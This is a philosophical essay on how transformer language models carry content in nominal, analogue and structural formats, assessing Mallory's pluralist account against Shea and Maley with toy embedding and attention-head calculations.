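# Multiple Representational Formats in Language Models and the Ascription of Content and Belief

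## Vehicles, contents and formats in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every word or piece of a word that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Engineers and philosophers often explain this success by saying that the model represents words and their grammar, and perhaps also cities and countries. A representation in this sense is a state or process inside a system that is about something other than itself. When a model answers "Paris", what inside it carries that content, and in what form?

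In public, people often argue about what language models know without considering the format of the models' internal representations. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, examines the common assumption that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and asks what, if anything, they do know. Answering this requires some idea of which internal states could amount to knowledge, and states can carry the same content in quite different formats. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a single network uses several of these formats at once. To evaluate his claim, we need some vocabulary from the philosophy of cognitive science and a basic understanding of how a transformer works.

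### Content, vehicle and format

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point out that very different vehicles can carry the same content. Coloured paper, binary code on a drive and a pattern of firing in a brain can all represent the face of Ursula von der Leyen. They add that only the properties to which an interpreter or system is sensitive help to make something the vehicle it is. On a paper map, the printed shapes and colours count, but the type of paper does not. The circuits of a digital computer distinguish two ranges of voltage, so a small change within one range does not change the vehicle.

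Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often use the word "feature" for both content and vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples, including a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. That paper says that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but it also counts dog heads as features, which puts them in the world. The essay proposes asking separately what a model represents (a question about contents) and which part of the network does the representing (a question about vehicles).

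Format is harder to see than vehicle or content, but research on baboons helps illustrate it. Female baboons live in troops with a ranking of families and another within each family, and their behaviour suggests that they keep track of both. Suppose we already know that the vehicles are patterns of neural activity and that the contents concern who outranks whom. We still wouldn't know the format. The baboon's brain might hold a long list of separate items (X outranks Y, X outranks Z), in which case a rise in X's status would require many corrections. Or it might hold something closer to a tree diagram, where moving one animal changes all its relations at once. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed the tree in 2009, partly because it would also explain what baboons can't do. An animal with a sentence-like code for rank should show similar flexibility elsewhere, and baboons don't. Vernazzani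 and Coelho Mollo doubt that brain processes should be described by comparison with public diagrams, but they take the case to show that knowing a representation's content and vehicle doesn't settle its format.

That question is about format, which is how differences among vehicles map to differences among contents, as determined by the operations that use the vehicles. Philosophers disagree about whether the mapping or the operations define a format, but any account has to include the operations. For example, a wire might sit at 4.8 volts on one occasion and 5.1 on another. In a digital circuit, both voltages may count as a 1, so the difference between them represents nothing. In a circuit that adds voltages, the same difference may represent a difference in some measured quantity. The voltages are the same in both circuits, but the format differs because the circuits use them differently.

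### Lanterns, dances and maps

The most useful taxonomy for language models comes from Nicholas Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, which distinguishes nominal, organised and structural representation. Shea credits the contrast between nominal and organised representation to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who introduced the idea of organisation in 2017.

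In a nominal code, all that matters about two vehicles is whether they are the same or different. The standard example is Paul Revere's code. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston was to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. Two lanterns don't stand for more of anything than one does, and the reverse assignment would have worked equally well if both men had known of it. Vervet monkeys have a natural nominal code. They give different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and the hearers look up, look down or climb, but no relation among the calls reflects a relation among the predators. Vervets could have evolved one call, or thirteen, each with its own mechanism.

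If Revere and the sexton had used the brightness of a lantern to signal the size of the approaching army, they would have had an organised code, in which similar vehicles carry similar contents under one systematic rule. Honeybees use such a code: more waggles in a returning bee's dance mean that the nectar is farther away. A single mechanism in the watching bees turns the number of waggles into a distance to fly, so the code extends to distances that no bee signalled while the mechanism was evolving.

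Shea gives an example from the brain, in which a neuron's firing rate represents a number of objects. In a simplified version, the number is proportional to the rate, so that 30 spikes per second stand for three objects and 50 for five. A third neuron that sums the two rates will fire at 80, which stands for eight under the same rule, so adding the rates also adds the numbers. An animal with separate detectors for three, seven and eleven petals couldn't add in this way. A code organised by firing rate also copes better with noise, because a small error in the rate causes only a small error in the number represented.

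Shea calls this "mere organization" when the individual vehicles have no meaningful parts. "Analogue" is the more common term, which Mallory also uses. It is harmless as long as readers don't take it to imply continuity, since analogue representations can be discrete, as with a bee's waggles, which come in whole numbers.

On a map, the gap between two dots represents the distance between two towns, so a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent. This is structural representation, which neither the dance nor the firing rate has. Shea's definition follows a line of work that includes *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (Swoyer, 1991), which ties the notion to its use. On that account, shared structure lets us learn about what a representation depicts by reasoning about the representation itself, as when someone lays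 a ruler across a map instead of walking. One bee dance may have twice as many waggles as another, but the bees never consider two dances together, so relations between dances carry no content.

The brain's best candidate for structural representation is the system of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. These cells also fire when the animal is planning a route. Activity then runs along chains of cells that correspond to possible routes, and picking the shortest chain from the start cell to the goal cell picks the shortest route. On Shea's reading, one cell's activation of another is itself a vehicle, with the content that the second place is near the first. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo stress that cells that stand for neighbouring places need not be neighbours in the hippocampus. Place cells therefore differ from a map in that co-activation,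 rather than physical distance, represents nearness.

Shea distinguishes the formats by which features of the vehicles appear in a content-free causal account of the processing. For the vervets, the account includes only which type of call occurred. For the adding circuit, it includes each neuron's firing rate and treats similar rates similarly, but it doesn't include the relation between a neuron's actual rate and other rates it might have had. For the place cells, the account must include a relation between cells, because what happens next depends on which cell activates which.

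The emphasis on causes is needed because correspondence alone is too easy to find. Given enough vehicles, some mapping from vehicles to things will preserve any relation. Even a naturally occurring correspondence can go unused. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) gives the example of animals whose alarm calls are louder the more agitated they are, and who are more agitated the closer the threat, so that loudness tracks closeness. If the hearers respond only to whether there was a call, this tracking plays no part in the communication, and the code is nominal. If they start responding to loudness, the same calls form an organised code, which might later become an exact rule, with a threat N metres away producing a call of 110 − N decibels. Responding to loudness in this way is called exploitation, which means that later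 processing uses a feature of the vehicles in a way that explains success at a task.

One vehicle can also belong to more than one code. Shea describes a hypothetical neural network whose internal states form a separate cluster for each individual the network recognises, with the clusters lined up by how dominant each individual looks. If later processing uses both identity and dominance, only whether states fall in the same cluster matters for identity, while position along the line matters for dominance. Assigning a single format to each component of a network would therefore be a mistake.

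### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. Following "The capital of France is" from input to output shows the candidate vehicles.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokeniser cuts a sentence of five common words into five tokens, one per word. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, and the network then works with these numbers.

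Each number picks out a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a list of hundreds or thousands of values, in other words a vector. The row for "France" is the same in every sentence, so at this stage the vector reflects nothing about context. (The network gets information about word order separately, and designs differ in how they supply it.)

Each of the five positions has a running vector, which starts as the embedding row. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from the running vectors and adds the result to them. The layers contain feed-forward networks, which work on each position separately, and attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions.

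An attention head works as follows. Let x be the running vector at the position the head is updating, say "is", and let y be the vector at that position or an earlier one, say "France". The head has two matrices of its own, W_Q and W_K. It multiplies x by the one to get a "query" and y by the other to get a "key", both with d entries, and computes a score:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d

The dot stands for the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have many entries.

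The head computes such a score for every permitted y and then turns the scores into shares using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The shares are all positive and add up to one. Suppose, for example, that d is 4 and that, leaving out "The" and "of", the dot products for "capital", "France" and "is" are 2, 6 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 1, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 1, so "France" gets about 84 per cent, "capital" 11 and "is" 4. The head then computes another vector from each y, mixes these vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the running vector at "is". This brings information about France to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

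The matrices differ from head to head, so a pair of positions that scores high in one head may score low in another. Each score depends on two vectors and can change when either one does.

After the last layer, the network compares the running vector at the final position with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the program that runs the model will usually pick it, append it to the text and run the model again on the six tokens.

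Training sets all the matrices. Developers run the network on enormous quantities of text and gradually adjust the matrices so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a chatbot, they then train the network further on conversations and human preferences. The training objective isn't a complete description of what goes on in the trained network, so researchers have to examine the network itself to find out. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens.

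### Weights, activations and evidence of use

The values in the matrices are the network's weights, which are fixed once training ends and are the same for every prompt. The vectors that the network computes from a particular input are its activations, and they exist only for that input. Mallory asks us to distinguish the contents stored in weights from the contents of activation vectors. Shea draws a similar line for place cells, where his claim concerns the chain of cells active during planning and leaves aside the standing connections that make the chain possible. So "where does the model store the capital of France?" is a question about weights, while "what does the vector at 'France' represent halfway through the layers?" is about activations. Embedding rows are weights, but when the network looks one up, the row becomes the first activation at that position.

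The easiest tool for investigating what an activation represents is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations. For example, a competent speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher might run thousands of such phrases through a model, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer, label each phrase by whether its subject is singular or plural, and look for a vector w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the formula also correctly sorts phrases that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information about the number of the subject.

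When a probe decodes information from a model's activations, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner point out that this kind of decoding is only correlational. In Planer and Godfrey-Smith's example of alarm calls, a probe trained on the loudness of the calls would predict the distance of the threat very well, even in a population where no hearer responds to loudness.

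To establish use, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been relying on that information. Other interventions replace an activation with the one the network computed for a different sentence. None of these methods is foolproof. Erasure may remove more than intended, so it helps to check that unrelated abilities survive. A null result may only mean that the network also carries the same information elsewhere.

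Showing that a model uses some information does not show what format the information is in, but Shea's test suggests which interventions to try. If a code is nominal, nudging an activation should make no relevant difference until it crosses a boundary, after which the network should treat it as a different item. If the code is analogue, small nudges in the right direction should produce small, orderly changes in what the model computes next. Structural representation is harder to test, because the obvious way to change a relation between two vehicles is to change one of the vehicles, and then it is unclear which change caused the effect. In a transformer, however, attention heads compute a separate number from each pair of activations, and an experimenter can overwrite that number without changing either activation.

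## The case for several formats in one network

Mallory's paper appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2026, and he briefly summarized its argument for an online symposium. In the summary, he assumes that a neural network can learn to represent its training data or more general features of that data. He then asks what the vehicles of these representations are and what format they have, and argues that neither question needs a single answer.

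The argument begins with an analogy to natural language, which has words that refer to objects, sentences that have truth conditions, and separate devices for marking whether a speaker is asserting, asking or ordering. The nervous system also appears to use several vehicles and formats. We can often analyse a complicated system of representation as several smaller ones that interact, so it wouldn't be surprising if a neural network worked this way too. The analogy removes a presumption in favour of one format, but it doesn't show that any network uses several. The positive case comes from examining what each of a transformer's operations is sensitive to.

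Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, read Mallory as warning against treating one type of component, such as single neurons, patterns of activation or regions of activation space, as the vehicle of representation. He also claims that some methods of tokenising text produce purely nominal representations, that other representations in the network are analogue, and that relations between activations can be structural representations where an attention head compares those activations. We can test these claims on a toy vocabulary of three words.

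### Token numbers

Suppose a tokeniser assigns 17 to "cold", 4 to "warm" and 902 to "hot". In the embedding matrix, the row for "cold" is (−1, 1), for "warm" (0, 1) and for "hot" (1, 1). The first entry rises with temperature, and the second is the same for all three words.

If we swap the numbers of "hot" and "cold" and also swap their rows, the tokeniser produces 17 instead of 902 for "hot", and the network looks up row 17 and gets (1, 1) as before. All later computation starts from the row, so the output stays the same, provided we also reorder the vectors that the network compares with its final activation, so that the program turns the winning number back into the right word. The same goes for any reshuffling of the whole vocabulary. If we change the numbers but leave the rows where they are, the network gets (−1, 1) for "hot" and processes the word as "cold".

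Engineers often describe the lookup as multiplying the embedding matrix by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the position given by the token's number and zeros everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so "hot" is as far from "warm" as from "Tuesday". The code is therefore nominal, because we can use it only to determine whether two tokens are the same.

Token numbers can, however, correlate with word frequency. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If developers number the tokens in the order of merging, frequent strings tend to get low numbers. A probe trained on the numbers alone could then guess how common a word is better than chance.

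The best reply is that the token number only selects a row of the embedding matrix. The network never adds two token numbers or checks which is larger, so it doesn't use their correlation with frequency, just as hearers don't use the loudness of an alarm call if they respond only to whether there was a call. The network may well represent how common a word is, but it has to do so in the row or in some later activation. This reply would not apply to a network that took in a number as a magnitude, for example by multiplying it by a fixed vector. Mallory claims only that some tokenisation methods are nominal, which leaves room for such cases.

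Another worry is that a token number may not represent anything. Shea notes that nominal representations such as Revere's lanterns have complete contents, like "the British are coming by sea", which can be true or false. The number 902 can't be true or false. A token number is more like a name. "Pam" looks more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but this doesn't affect who the names refer to. Names and lanterns both depend only on whether signs are the same or different, so the number still has a nominal format, even if its content is just a word.

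The lookup is part of the network and takes the number as its input, although a critic might object that the numbers lie outside the network because the tokeniser is a separate program. This supports pluralism only modestly, because if a language model uses a nominal code only at its input, everything after the first step could still be in one graded format.

### Directions

The embedding rows themselves seem to hold some information about meaning, so not all of it is added later. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 rows into 200 clusters by their position in the embedding space and listed 67 whose members clearly belong together in meaning, such as countries, body parts and time zones.

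In the toy vocabulary, the steps from "cold" to "warm" and from "warm" to "hot" are both (1, 0), so adding the same vector makes the same change in content. A later operation that takes the dot product of a row with (1, 0) will get −1 for "cold", 0 for "warm" and 1 for "hot". If we change the row for "hot" slightly, to (1.1, 1), the result moves from 1 to 1.1. Changing the token number from 902 to 903 instead makes the network fetch the row for whichever word has that number, perhaps "parliament".

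Mallory takes the vehicles here to be directions in the embedding space. He describes a direction as a geometric abstraction over the values in the network, so it needn't line up with any single neuron. If we rotate all three rows by 45 degrees around the origin, each step up in temperature changes both entries by about 0.7. Temperature still has a direction, but that direction no longer lines up with a single entry. The rotation leaves the dot products between the rows unchanged.

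The geometry is also partly arbitrary, but much less so than the token numbers, because the network's operations constrain how the rows are arranged. We can renumber a vocabulary in any way, provided we move the rows to match. We can change the rows' values only in ways that the matrices applied to them can undo. In the toy network, those matrices can undo a rotation or a stretch of the whole space. They can't undo a swap of "warm" and "hot" that leaves "cold" in place, because multiplying by a matrix keeps halfway points halfway, and "warm" would no longer be halfway between the other two.

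In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory studies an algorithm for generating word embeddings and distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. He uses a teleosemantic theory, on which a representation's content depends on what the mechanisms that use it need to do their job. He argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. In the toy vocabulary, for example, adding (1, 0) to an embedding corresponds to a fixed rise in temperature.

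### What an attention head adds

Reading off temperature with (1, 0) uses one row at a time, much as a bee responds to one dance at a time. The rows for "hot" and "cold" are related, but the operation doesn't depend on how. Mallory turns to attention heads for structural representation, and in particular to the matrix QKᵀ. Q contains the query for each position in the text and K the key, and their product is a table with one number for every pair of positions.

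Suppose that W_Q and W_K are both identity matrices, which leave vectors as they are. The queries and keys are then just the embeddings, and the dot products are as follows, with the word that supplies the query on the left:

| | cold | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| warm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hot | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If we ignore any information about word order, the head updates the vector at "hot" in the text "cold warm hot" using the bottom row of the table. It divides the entries in that row by √2, because the keys have two entries, which gives scores of 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The exponentials are 1, 2.03 and 4.11, and their sum is 7.14, so "cold" gets a share of about 0.14, "warm" 0.28 and "hot" 0.58. If the head mixes the embeddings themselves, the mixture is about (0.44, 1). In the text "hot warm cold", the last word is "cold", so "cold" gets 0.58 and "hot" gets 0.14, and the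 mixture is (−0.44, 1). What the head adds at the last word therefore depends on how that word's vector compares with the others.

Mallory argues that the information in relations between embeddings stays implicit until some operation makes it accessible. Attention heads do this, which he thinks is why they are expressively powerful. Like Shea, he counts a relation as representing something only if the network exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, similarly argues that a structural correspondence must play an appropriate role to ground content.

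This requirement is stricter than it may appear, because a head can compute a relation that the network then doesn't use. Suppose W_Q is still the identity, but W_K rotates each vector by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For two words with temperatures s and t, the query is (s, 1), the key is (−1, t), and their dot product is t − s. "Cold" scores 2 against "hot", and "hot" scores −2 against "cold". Each score is how many steps hotter the second word is than the first, so the scores look like a perfect structural representation of "hotter than".

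Softmax, however, depends only on the differences among the scores for one query. Against "cold", "warm" and "hot", the query from "hot" scores −2, −1 and 0, and the query from "cold" scores 0, 1 and 2. Both sets of scores produce the same shares, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58. The head therefore gives hotter words larger shares, whichever word comes last and supplies the query. The scores contain the comparison, but nothing computed after them depends on it, so by Mallory's criterion they don't represent that one thing is hotter than another.

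In the version with identity matrices, the shares do depend on which word supplies the query. But the toy network still has no task to succeed at, so the example shows only that a head can make a relation available.

### Dot products and distances

Mallory speaks of content in the distances between activations, but an attention head that uses a dot product doesn't measure distance. If the vocabulary had a fourth word with the row (0, 2), its dot product with "hot" would be 2, the same as that of "hot" with itself, even though the new row would be √2 away from "hot". "Warm" is closer to "hot", at a distance of 1, but their dot product is only 1. Even among the original three words, "warm" has a dot product of 1 with each, including itself, so if it comes last, each word gets a third of the weight, although "warm" is at distance zero from itself.

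The two quantities are related by a simple formula. Writing |x| for the length of a vector x,

x · y = (|x|² + |y|² − |x − y|²) / 2

Here x is the query, y is a key, and |x − y| is the distance between them. The term |x|² is the same for every score from a given query, so it has no effect after softmax. If all the keys have the same length, |y|² has no effect either, so the shares depend only on distance and the nearest key gets the largest share. In the toy vocabulary, dot product and distance give different results because the row for "warm" is shorter than the others.

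A defender of Mallory can point out that most transformers rescale activations to a roughly standard length before each attention layer, and that some also rescale the queries and keys. Some evidence also suggests that direction matters more to attention than length does. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares equally large changes to direction and length in the Pythia family of models. It traces only about 30 per cent of the effect of direction to attention, and a similar share of the effect of length to the rescaling steps.

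That defence works when the keys have equal lengths, and even then it concerns distances between queries and keys, which the learned matrices may have changed a good deal. It doesn't cover distances between the activations themselves. If we double the first entry of every embedding row and have W_Q and W_K halve it again, "hot" and "cold" are 4 apart instead of 2, but every score stays the same. Since this distance can double without affecting anything the head computes, the head isn't using it.

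A distance is also symmetric, but a head's scores needn't be. "Hot" is as far from "cold" as "cold" is from "hot", but in the head with the quarter turn, the score was −2 in one direction and 2 in the other. Training doesn't push W_Q and W_K to be equal, so we should expect asymmetry.

The best reply is to give up the word "distance" and keep the rest of the argument. Shea's definition of structural representation requires a relation between vehicles, and any relation will do if it plays the right role. Mallory could easily accept this change, since he gives the dot product as an example of an operation that computes relations between embeddings. The change would also help him, because a symmetric distance couldn't represent an asymmetric relation, such as Paris being the capital of France.

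The change does make contents harder to find. We naturally interpret nearness as similarity, but a score from two learned matrices has no default interpretation, so we would have to work out for each head which relation, if any, its scores represent. A plot showing that similar words are close together in activation space wouldn't be enough to establish this.

### Medium and format

In asking how many dimensions an activation vector uses to represent something, Mallory distinguishes the medium from the format. For the medium, D_M is the number of dimensions in which it can vary, and for the format, D_V is the number of those dimensions to which the operations that use the medium are sensitive. He introduces the distinction in reply to Maley, who argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are just analogue ones. Mallory concedes to Maley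 only that homomorphism is a better basis for the definitions than isomorphism.

If a head's W_Q and W_K both keep the first entry of a vector and set the second to zero, the head is sensitive to only one of the two dimensions along which the toy rows vary. Adding more entries to every row wouldn't change the head's scores, as long as the matrices ignored them. For this reason Mallory says that adding dimensions to a medium doesn't produce structural representation.

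Structural representation also doesn't require many dimensions. If the embeddings were single numbers, −1, 0 and 1, an attention head could still multiply them in pairs. "Hot" would score −1, 0 and 1 against the three words, and the attention shares would still depend on the pair.

In real models, the gap between medium and format can be large. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, activations have 768 entries, and each layer has 12 attention heads, which leaves 64 entries for each head's queries and keys. The matrix that computes a head's query therefore maps 768 entries to 64, so an activation can change a lot along at least 704 independent directions without changing the query. The same change might strongly affect another head in the same layer, or the feed-forward network.

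So a single activation can be part of an analogue code for a feed-forward network and one side of a structural representation for an attention head. This gives pluralism a firmer basis than the analogy with natural language does, but it may also make pluralism too easy to establish. A large transformer has thousands of heads, and if each reads different dimensions, the model might count as having thousands of formats.

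Mallory can answer that operations don't differ in format just because they read different dimensions. Two heads that both compare pairs of vectors use the same kind of code, even if one compares them by temperature and the other by grammatical number. The format depends on whether an operation responds only to sameness, to graded differences in a single vehicle, or to a relation between vehicles. Counted this way, the number of formats doesn't grow with the number of heads. The claim that a network has all three could also be false, because a network with no operation on pairs of vehicles would have no structural representation.

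### Recurrent networks

Mallory thinks that recurrent networks are like this. These networks were the usual choice for processing language before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the simplest kind, the update is

h_new = tanh(W h_old + U x)

where x is the embedding of the current token, W and U are learned matrices, and tanh squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. When the network reaches "hot" in "cold warm hot", it no longer has separate vectors for "cold" and "warm". It has a hidden state into which it has compressed both, and it adds a transformed version of "hot" to a transformed version of that state. Mallory says that information about relations between the embeddings may be implicit in such a network, but that there is no operation, such as a dot product, for computing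 them.

This is too strong as a claim about what recurrent networks can do. The product of two numbers a and b equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4, and a network with enough units can approximate squares, so even a simple recurrent network could learn to multiply entries of its state by entries of the current embedding. Mallory can reply that the network would have to learn this circuit from simpler operations, whereas the comparison is built into every attention head of a transformer. The architectures do differ in what they make easy, but if a recurrent network learned the circuit and used it to succeed at a task, the result would count as structural representation by his own criterion.

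Gated recurrent networks make the comparison easier still. At each step they compute a set of numbers between 0 and 1, called a gate, from the current embedding and the old state, and multiply the old state by the gate entry by entry. A dot product is an entry-by-entry product followed by a sum, and the next matrix in the network can supply a weighted version of the sum. So these networks do multiply vectors together, but the vectors are a gate and a state that blends all the earlier tokens. Unless training has led the network to keep "cold" and "warm" in separate parts of the state, it can't compare "hot" with each of them. This is the best reply on Mallory's behalf, and it shifts the contrast from whether a network can compare vectors to which vectors it still has available.

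State-space models, which are more recent, pose a harder problem. They also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and in selective versions such as Mamba, the current token affects both what the network writes to the state and what it reads from it. In a simplified version, each token has a key k, a value v and a query q. At every step, the network adds v × k to the state and outputs the dot product of the state and the current query.

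Let the keys and queries be the toy embeddings and the values be the temperatures, −1, 0 and 1. The state starts at (0, 0). "Cold" adds −1 × (−1, 1), so the state becomes (1, −1). "Warm" adds nothing, because its value is 0. "Hot" adds (1, 1), so the state becomes (2, 0). The query for "hot" is (1, 1), and its dot product with the state is 2.

An attention head without division or softmax computes the dot products 0, 1 and 2, multiplies each by the value of its word, and adds the results: 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The output is the same because the dot product of a query with a sum of vectors always equals the sum of its dot products with each vector. Mamba's actual update is more complicated and lets older contributions fade, but its output also contains a product of something computed from the current token and something computed from each earlier one.

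This is awkward for Mallory, who claims first that attention heads contain vehicles that recurrent networks lack, and second that heads increase a network's expressive power by exploiting those vehicles. In the head without softmax, the relation between "hot" and "warm" appears as a separate number, 1, which the recurrent version never computes. If format depends on the operations a network performs, the head may contain a structural representation that the recurrent version lacks. But the two produce the same output for every text, so the extra vehicles can't make the head more expressive. Mallory could say instead that the recurrent version exploits the same relations in compressed form, but then he would have to give up his first claim.

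Softmax gives him his best reply. A standard attention head applies an exponential to each score before mixing, so it needs the scores separately, and adding everything into one state of fixed size no longer gives the same result. A fixed-size state can also hold only so much. In two dimensions, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other, so a state built from such keys can store two values without interference, but not three. A transformer avoids this by keeping every earlier key, but its memory then grows with the length of the text.

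There is a real contrast between keeping earlier vectors apart for separate comparison and blending them into one state, but it doesn't match the division between transformers and recurrent networks. Engineers first added attention to recurrent networks for translation, and some current language models alternate attention layers with state-space layers. Mallory advises us to look at the particular operations that an architecture implements, and in a mixed model, one layer can keep earlier vectors apart while the next blends them.

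## Rival views on how many formats there are

Maley argues that analogue and structural representation are the same thing. If he is right, a transformer has at most two of the three formats that Mallory finds in it. Maley thinks the two names come from two literatures. Writers on analogue computers used thermometers and dials as their examples, while neuroscientists and philosophers of mind used maps, and neither group noticed that both were describing the same thing.

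### From thermometer to map

The column of liquid in a thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital display also changes, but Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation* that the digits "74" are only a different pattern from "73", while a column of 74 cm is taller than one of 73 cm. He says that the column's height in a wall thermometer varies with respect to time, because temperature and height both change as time passes. Time is therefore the independent variable, and the representation has one dimension.

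The grey level in a greyscale photograph varies with horizontal and vertical position but not over time, so there are two independent variables. The photograph preserves structure in two ways, because lighter greys stand for brighter parts of the scene and points farther to the left stand for parts of the scene farther to the left. The floor plan of a shopping centre keeps the arrangement of points but drops the grey levels, so a "you are here" dot is either present or absent. The spatial relations among the plan's markers match those among the shops, which is the standard example of structural representation.

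It is hard to say where in this sequence a new kind of representation begins. An array of thermometers across a region, read at the same moment, is a heat map, and a series of photographs is a video. Maley uses these cases against the philosopher Marco Facchin, who sorts structural representations into four kinds, partly by whether they involve one vehicle or several. On Facchin's scheme, a single thermometer counts as many vehicles, one for each height, while a heat map made from dozens of thermometers would seem to count as one.

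Maley's scheme also fits the toy vocabulary from the last section. In the text "cold warm hot", the first entries of the three vectors are −1, 0 and 1. If we treat position in the text as the independent variable, these values form something like a photograph one pixel high. A single activation then differs from the whole row only in its number of dimensions.

### A hundred and one heights

Maley's definition relies on the idea of a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves a relation. Write f(t) for the height that represents temperature t. Maley requires f to be monotonic, which for a thermometer means that

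if t₁ ≤ t₂, then f(t₁) ≤ f(t₂).

An isomorphism must meet stricter conditions. It pairs the items in two sets one to one, with none left over, and a relation holds between two items in one set exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other.

Suppose that a thermometer covers 0 to 100 degrees and that its column moves only in steps of one centimetre, from 0 to 100. It has 101 heights for a continuum of temperatures, so there can't be an isomorphism between them. There can be a monotonic homomorphism, for instance one that gives every temperature from 22 up to 23 degrees the height 22 cm. If the column rises, the temperature must have risen, but the temperature can rise a little while the column stays where it is. The smallest difference that the instrument can represent is its resolution. (Maley also states the condition with "less than" on both sides, which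 is too strong for this case. 22.3 is less than 22.4, but the column is equally tall for both.)

Homomorphisms are easy to construct, so Maley also requires the relations they preserve to be the natural orderings of magnitudes, such as "taller than" and "hotter than". Without this requirement, we could map 0 degrees to 12 cm, 1 degree to 44 cm and 2 degrees to 5 cm, and then invent an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The mapping would preserve the invented ordering, but nobody could use the result as an ordinary thermometer.

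Mallory originally defined analogue and structural representation in terms of partial isomorphism, which lets some items go unmapped but doesn't let two vehicles share a content. He now agrees with Maley that this was a mistake and that homomorphism is the better notion, because a system of representation may contain redundancy.

This reason differs from Maley's and concerns a mapping in the opposite direction. Maley's function maps temperatures to heights and lets many temperatures share one height, while Mallory's maps vehicles to contents and lets many vehicles share one content. In the toy network, an operation that takes the dot product with (1, 0) returns 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, 5), so the two vectors are redundant vehicles for the same temperature for that operation. This redundancy is different from coarse resolution, which arises because the vocabulary has only three words for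 all temperatures, so 33 and 36 degrees may both come out as "hot".

A real code can be both redundant and coarse, so that one temperature has several possible vehicles and one vehicle covers several temperatures. There is then no function in either direction between temperatures and vehicles. We can still give each vehicle one content if we distinguish that content from the exact temperature. For example, a column of 22 cm can have the content "at least 22 degrees but below 23", even though many exact temperatures fit that content and other vehicles may share it. Maley and Mallory can then both be right, because how finely the contents divide up the world (resolution) is a separate matter from how many vehicles each content has (redundancy).

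Mallory's definition allows less redundancy than he may want. It requires that two vehicles stand in a given relation if and only if their contents stand in the corresponding relation. Suppose that (1, 1) and (1.01, 1) both mean "hot" and that the relation between vehicles is "has a larger first entry". The second vector has the larger first entry, but its content isn't hotter, so the mapping doesn't meet the definition. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 5) can both mean "hot", because they differ only in an entry that the relation ignores. If we want small errors along the temperature direction to leave the content unchanged, we need Maley's weaker condition, which lets two vehicles have the same content when one ranks above the other, but doesn't let their contents rank in the opposite order.

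### Whether use makes a new kind

Mallory doesn't concede Maley's main thesis. He still holds that an analogue code becomes structural only when some computation acts on the relations between its vehicles. So the row of values −1, 0, 1 in "cold warm hot" isn't structural just because it may look like a strip of photograph.

Maley answers this kind of argument in discussing the philosopher Marc Artiga. He thinks we should distinguish a representation from the computations that operate on it. A simple anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head spins, and does little with this beyond keeping a running average. The Norden bombsight, an aiming device for bomber aircraft, represents wind speed by the angle of a dial, and several thousand moving parts use that angle to calculate when to release the bombs. Both devices contain an analogue representation of wind speed, though they process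 it very differently. A photograph isn't a mechanism, so a definition of analogue representation that requires a mechanism would exclude one of the clearest examples.

The comparison shows that the complexity of later processing doesn't determine the kind of representation. But Mallory's claim is about what the processing responds to. In both devices it responds to one magnitude at a time, so he too would call both representations analogue. The photograph is a better example for Maley, but it relies on our ability to compare any two points in a photograph and our practice of doing so. Nobody looks at a network's activations to run it, so only the network's own operations can compare them.

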